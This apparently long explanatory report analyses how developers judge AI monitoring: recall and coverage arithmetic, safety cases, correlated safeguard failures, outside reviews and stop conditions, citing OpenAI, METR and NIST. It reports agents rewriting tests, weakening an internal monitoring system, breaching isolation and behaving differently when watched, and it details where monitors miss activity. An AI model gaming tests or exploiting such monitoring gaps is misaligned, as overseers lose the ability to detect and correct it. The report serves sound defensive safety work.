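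If a developer kept every detector out of training, it couldn't train on the flagged cases, which are some of its best examples of what the model should stop doing. OpenAI trains reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. A developer could reasonably train with some detectors and keep at least one, preferably built differently, only for measuring the result. It can still learn from the cases this detector flags by writing new training tasks about the suspected cause, with different tools and obstacles, and scoring them without the detector's verdicts.

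Developers also have to avoid using the monitor to choose between repairs. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, and each has a 5% chance of raising no flags even though nothing is fixed. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will do so. If the developer picks the version with the fewest flags, it may well pick that one, even though no grader used the monitor's scores. OpenAI tracks flags during training and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. That is sensible, since the alternative is to ignore warnings, but a developer that restarts a run until the flags disappear is effectively training on them.

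A monitor can lose its value as models change, even if nobody has trained against it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests, during training and before release, of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A repair that made the model behave better but hid more of what it was doing would do badly on such a test. The repair could still be worth making if the other evidence for it were strong enough.

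### How many clean sessions confirm a repair

In the running example, the agent attempts harm in about one session in 1,000. Suppose the developer retrains it and claims that the rate is now below one in 10,000. Under the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 3/(p × r) independent sessions without a correct flag to be 95% confident in that claim, where p is the claimed limit and r is the monitor's recall. That is about 30,000 sessions with perfect recall, but about 50,000 with a recall of 0.6, because the monitor would miss two harmful sessions in five.

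| Claimed rate, below | Clean sessions needed, recall 1.0 | Recall 0.6 | Recall 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 10,000 sessions a day, running 50,000 sessions takes five days. But a model that is only a little better than the claim will usually fail the test. If the true rate is one in 20,000, the monitor will flag an average of 1.5 harmful sessions out of 50,000, and there is a 22% chance that it flags none. The model has a 90% chance of passing only if it attempts harm in fewer than about one session in 285,000. One correct flag doesn't prove that the repair failed, but it raises the number of sessions needed to support the same claim from 50,000 to about 79,000.

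The sessions also count as clean only if somebody has ruled out every false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action, with independent mistakes and 100 actions per session, about 4,800 of the 50,000 sessions will contain a flag. Checking them at half an hour each takes about 2,400 hours, or 400 days for one reviewer reading six hours a day. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the real cases, the combined recall falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the developer needs 62,500 sessions.

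The recall figure is a bigger problem, because the developer measured it on the model's behaviour before the repair. If retraining has replaced the old misbehaviour with something less familiar, as when the agent began rewriting tests, recall may be much lower for what remains. If it has fallen from 0.6 to 0.06, 50,000 clean sessions show only that the rate of misbehaviour is below one in 1,000, which was the rate before the repair. The developer therefore needs new test cases after a repair, and has to guess again what the remaining misbehaviour would look like.

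Later training can undo a genuine repair. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A new model can also lose improvements made in an earlier one, as GPT-6.1 Astra did on honesty. A developer that releases a new version every month has to restart the count with each release.

The calculation is invalid if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. The monitor watched all 50,000 sessions, so they show only how the model acts under monitoring, and five million more monitored sessions would have the same limitation. Such a model might do little harm as long as the monitoring was complete and the model knew it. But the developer could never safely reduce the monitoring, and any gap the model noticed could bring the misbehaviour back.

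## How can anyone judge whether the monitoring is good enough?

Monitoring works only if it covers the harmful actions, identifies them as harmful and triggers a response in time. Outsiders usually get evidence for only one of these, such as high recall in a test, so they can't tell whether the monitoring works as a whole.

Engineers in dangerous industries deal with this problem by writing a safety case. The developer states every claim that the case's conclusion depends on, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The paper argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method.

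A safety case applies to one use in one environment. A case for an agent that edits a company's test software doesn't cover the same agent once somebody connects it to the payment system.

### A safety case for a monitored agent

Take the agent that makes ten harmful attempts in a million actions a day. Suppose its developer wants to show that, in internal software work, at most three attempts a day succeed and none does damage the company can't undo. The argument might rest on six claims.

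| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms in scope:** the developer has listed the harms the agent could do, and none is irreversible | A list of every tool and permission; tested backups and isolation | A harm that isn't on the list, or a new tool |
| **Coverage:** the monitor scores 95% of the agent's activity | A daily count of the model's calls against the calls the monitor scored | A gap between the counts that nobody can explain |
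| **Recall:** the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions it sees | Tests on new cases, repeated for each version of the model | A serious harmful action that the monitor passed; signs that the model recognises the tests |
| **Review capacity:** reviewers read every flag in time and recognise 90% of the real ones | Waiting times; results on planted cases | A backlog, or too many missed planted cases |
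| **Response time:** the response stops 90% of the attempts that reviewers recognise | Unannounced drills at all hours | A late stop in a real incident |
| **Stopping:** the developer will stop relying on the monitor if another claim fails | Written conditions and a named person with authority to act | Work that went on after a condition was met |

Multiplying the four percentages shows that the developer stops 69% of all attempts, so about 3.1 a day succeed. The case fails by its own standard, even though each percentage is at least 90%. Raising coverage to 98% would reduce the successful attempts to 2.9 a day.

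If a developer is 90% sure of each of the six claims, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

Each row also needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. In the agent's case, the evidence for recall might be that the monitor caught 270 of 300 staged attempts, but the claim is about real attempts. The developer has to explain why the staged attempts resemble real ones, and this explanation is probably the weakest step in the case. It also goes out of date. OpenAI notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

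A developer can make its safety case look stronger by listing fewer harms. Many AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one influential framework defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could do that much damage. Including small harms also helps a developer judge the monitor, because stolen passwords and faked test results may happen often enough to show what it misses. A developer that counts only catastrophes may learn nothing about the monitor's recall until one occurs.

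To support the response claim, the developer would need 29 unannounced drills in a row without a failure, which would show with 95% confidence that the response fails less than 10% of the time. Each drill has to be timed from when the agent acts, because timing it from the first flag would leave out the wait before the monitor checks the agent's work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's model reviewer checks frontier training runs and internal coding work when an agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work, and that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

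Even if every claim is true, some attempts will succeed. Safety engineers call the remaining risk the residual risk, and a named risk owner has to accept it or spend more to reduce it. British regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If wider coverage would prevent $14,000 of damage a day, the developer would probably have to pay for it even at $20,000 a day.

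This principle helps less than Feakins and colleagues suggest with catastrophic risks, where even a tiny probability of an enormous harm dominates the assessment. If a harm has no upper limit, no cost of preventing it is disproportionate, so the risk owner can no longer use the principle to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

### How far developers have got

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. The proposal also calls for tamper-proof records of agents' actions that investigators can rely on later.

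OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't specify what a safety case for a released model should contain.

Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has found it misbehaving. In contrast, the argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of it. AI developers also lack standards to work from. A car maker can look up the safety level a component needs in an international standard, but no such standard gives the recall that a monitor must reach.

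Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires every research job in which agents run to have a link to an approved safety case. This makes the case hard to skip, but it may also encourage staff to treat it as a form to fill in, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". One way to detect this would be to check how often reviewers reject a case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure that OpenAI's September proposals would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if the company carried them out in full.

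### How much the monitor sees

A monitor with 95% recall that covers 80% of a model's activity catches 76% of harmful actions overall, if they are spread evenly. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would catch 80%. Extending the original monitor to all activity would catch 95%, so in this example increasing coverage helps more than improving recall.

Harmful actions may not be spread evenly. If half of them fall in the uncovered fifth, the same monitor catches only 47.5%. The developer needs to know what share of the harmful actions its monitor covers, but can't measure this directly. It can look at what kind of work it has left out, such as the cybersecurity evaluations in which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of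 the traffic that contained its incidents. If an incident was confined to one transcript, the sample had a 1 in 500 chance of including it. A developer shouldn't count traffic like this as covered.

OpenAI's monitoring coverage has grown quickly. Before August 2026, the company did not monitor some of the runs in which a model had tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then extended its monitoring and response rules to all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and to all of Astra's work with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by the end of October, OpenAI was also monitoring all internal traffic of its coding agent Codex and most workloads of models it rated above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

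In November, OpenAI said that it monitored frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments with tools. If "most" means 60% of activity, a recall of 95% on monitored activity gives an overall recall of 57%. If it means 99%, the overall recall is 94%. Monitoring most settings also may not mean monitoring most activity, because a single unmonitored setting may account for much of a model's use.

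Actual coverage can be lower than the developer intends. METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. A developer can measure coverage by comparing the number of calls its servers answered with the number the monitor scored. If the servers answered a million calls and the monitor scored 900,000, coverage is 90%. OpenAI's Control Room could help, because every research job now needs an identification number before a model will produce output for it. The company could compare its list of jobs with the monitor's records.

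Monitoring also depends on someone being there to respond to an alarm. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to people work only during office hours, and that the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour work week covers 24% of the time in which an agent can run. For harms that develop within an hour, running a monitor all week is not much better than running it only during those 40 hours if nobody responds outside them.

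### Whether the layers fail together

OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm or limit it. How much this helps depends on how far their failures overlap: two monitors that each miss 10% of attempts together miss anywhere from 1%, if their misses are independent, to 10%. If m is the share that each monitor misses and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

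share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

When m is 10%, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

The developer can estimate the overlap by giving both monitors the same 300 staged attempts. Suppose the first monitor misses 30 of them. If the second misses only three of those 30, the misses look independent, though with so few cases the true rate at which both miss could be from about 0.2% to 2.7%. If the second misses 15 of the 30, the joint miss rate is about 5%, and the second monitor adds much less than its own recall suggests.

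This calculation applies only when both monitors see every action and either can raise the alarm. OpenAI's stages mostly work in sequence, so an attempt that any one stage misses usually goes undetected. In that arrangement, it is better if the stages miss the same attempts. Leaving aside the random 5% that OpenAI also reviews, two stages that each miss 10% together miss 19% if their misses are independent, but only 10% if their misses are the same. A safety case that counted these stages as separate chances to catch the model would greatly overstate the protection.

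Different kinds of safeguard can also fail together. In July, OpenAI's isolation failed in evaluations that had no active monitors for misalignment, so the company had neither safeguard working. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during routine coding work. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor fails independently of the model it watches.

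### Who checks the claims

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, but this is a good answer only if somebody also collects the evidence against the system.

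Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Writing down in advance what would defeat each claim, as in the table above, partly serves the same purpose, because reviewers then know what to look for.

Outside reviewers have little to compare a company's figures with. In NIST's review of monitoring practice, Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that deployed AI systems need monitoring, but few validated methods and no settled vocabulary. A reviewer therefore can't easily tell whether a recall of 90% is good, or whether two companies mean the same thing by it. Practitioners also told NIST that organisations share too little information about incidents and model components, and that people with the right skills are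 hard to hire. How often to monitor and how much people should check automated monitors' work remained open questions.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a later NIST report, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. They also found incidents hard to reproduce because an AI system can respond differently each time, which makes it harder for an outsider to check a developer's account of what happened.

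The METR and Redwood review of OpenAI shows both the value of outside checks and their limits in late 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's code, documents and some technical staff for three weeks. Two researchers were enough to find the weaknesses described earlier, but they assessed the system as it stood on July 21, before most of the expansion. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

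A developer can estimate roughly how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by comparing two independent reviews. Suppose one team finds six weaknesses and another finds five, with three on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so its five are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of ten. The two lists contain eight, leaving about two undiscovered. If the lists had nothing in common, the developer should expect many more. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find.

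METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and, according to Diario TI, concluded in October that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the safeguards. On that view, monitoring is not yet what prevents a catastrophe, and the argument that the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

Other claims still lack outside checks. When OpenAI announced the result of its replay of the July attack, nobody had published an independent validation of it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI gave no independent test results for its stopping system and did not say how often false alarms had stopped work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could give reviewers the common measures they lack, though its founders would be companies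 they review.

### When to stop relying on the monitor

In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for misbehaviour. They also advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Some blocked attempts would count as near-misses, which the agencies define, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

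A developer still has to turn such policies into conditions that its staff can observe. The conditions for the agent in the example might be the following, though the thresholds are invented.

| What staff observe | Threshold | Claim it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| A flag that nobody has read | Older than one day | Review capacity |
| A late stop after a top-priority alarm | One | Response time |
| A serious case found only by random audit | One | Recall |
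| Calls that the monitor did not score | More than 5% in a day | Coverage |
| A monitor that is offline, or that someone or something has altered without approval | Any | Coverage and recall |
| A new model, tool or monitor in use before new tests | Any | Harms in scope and recall |

The first condition uses the age of the oldest flag because a backlog can build up slowly. Fourteen reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can clear 1,008 a day. If the number of flags rises from 1,000 to 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by only 92 a day, but after 20 days a new flag waits nearly two days for a reviewer.

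In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run. The missed deadline did no harm, but it still matters because it shows that the response can fail in a real incident, which drills may not have revealed. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to IT之家, the affected run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That wouldn't help if an engineer acknowledged the alert and then hesitated.

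The third condition is strict, even though one missed case is compatible with a recall of 90%, because an audit that reads 1% of the unflagged cases will find only about 1% of the misses. Finding one serious miss therefore suggests that there are about 100, though the true number could be anywhere from a few to more than 500.

When a condition is met, the developer has to stop using the monitor as a reason to consider the model safe. It can respond with a narrower measure than withdrawing the model, such as removing a tool. The fallback should cause little disruption, because some stops will be needless. If each of the six conditions has a 1% chance of being met by accident in a given week, the developer will stop about three times a year for no good reason. If every stop delays work by a week, managers will soon look for ways to overrule the conditions.

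Before relying on the monitor again, the developer needs new evidence for the claim that failed. If only the audit found a serious case, a month without alarms would not be enough, because the same monitor might have missed other serious cases that month.
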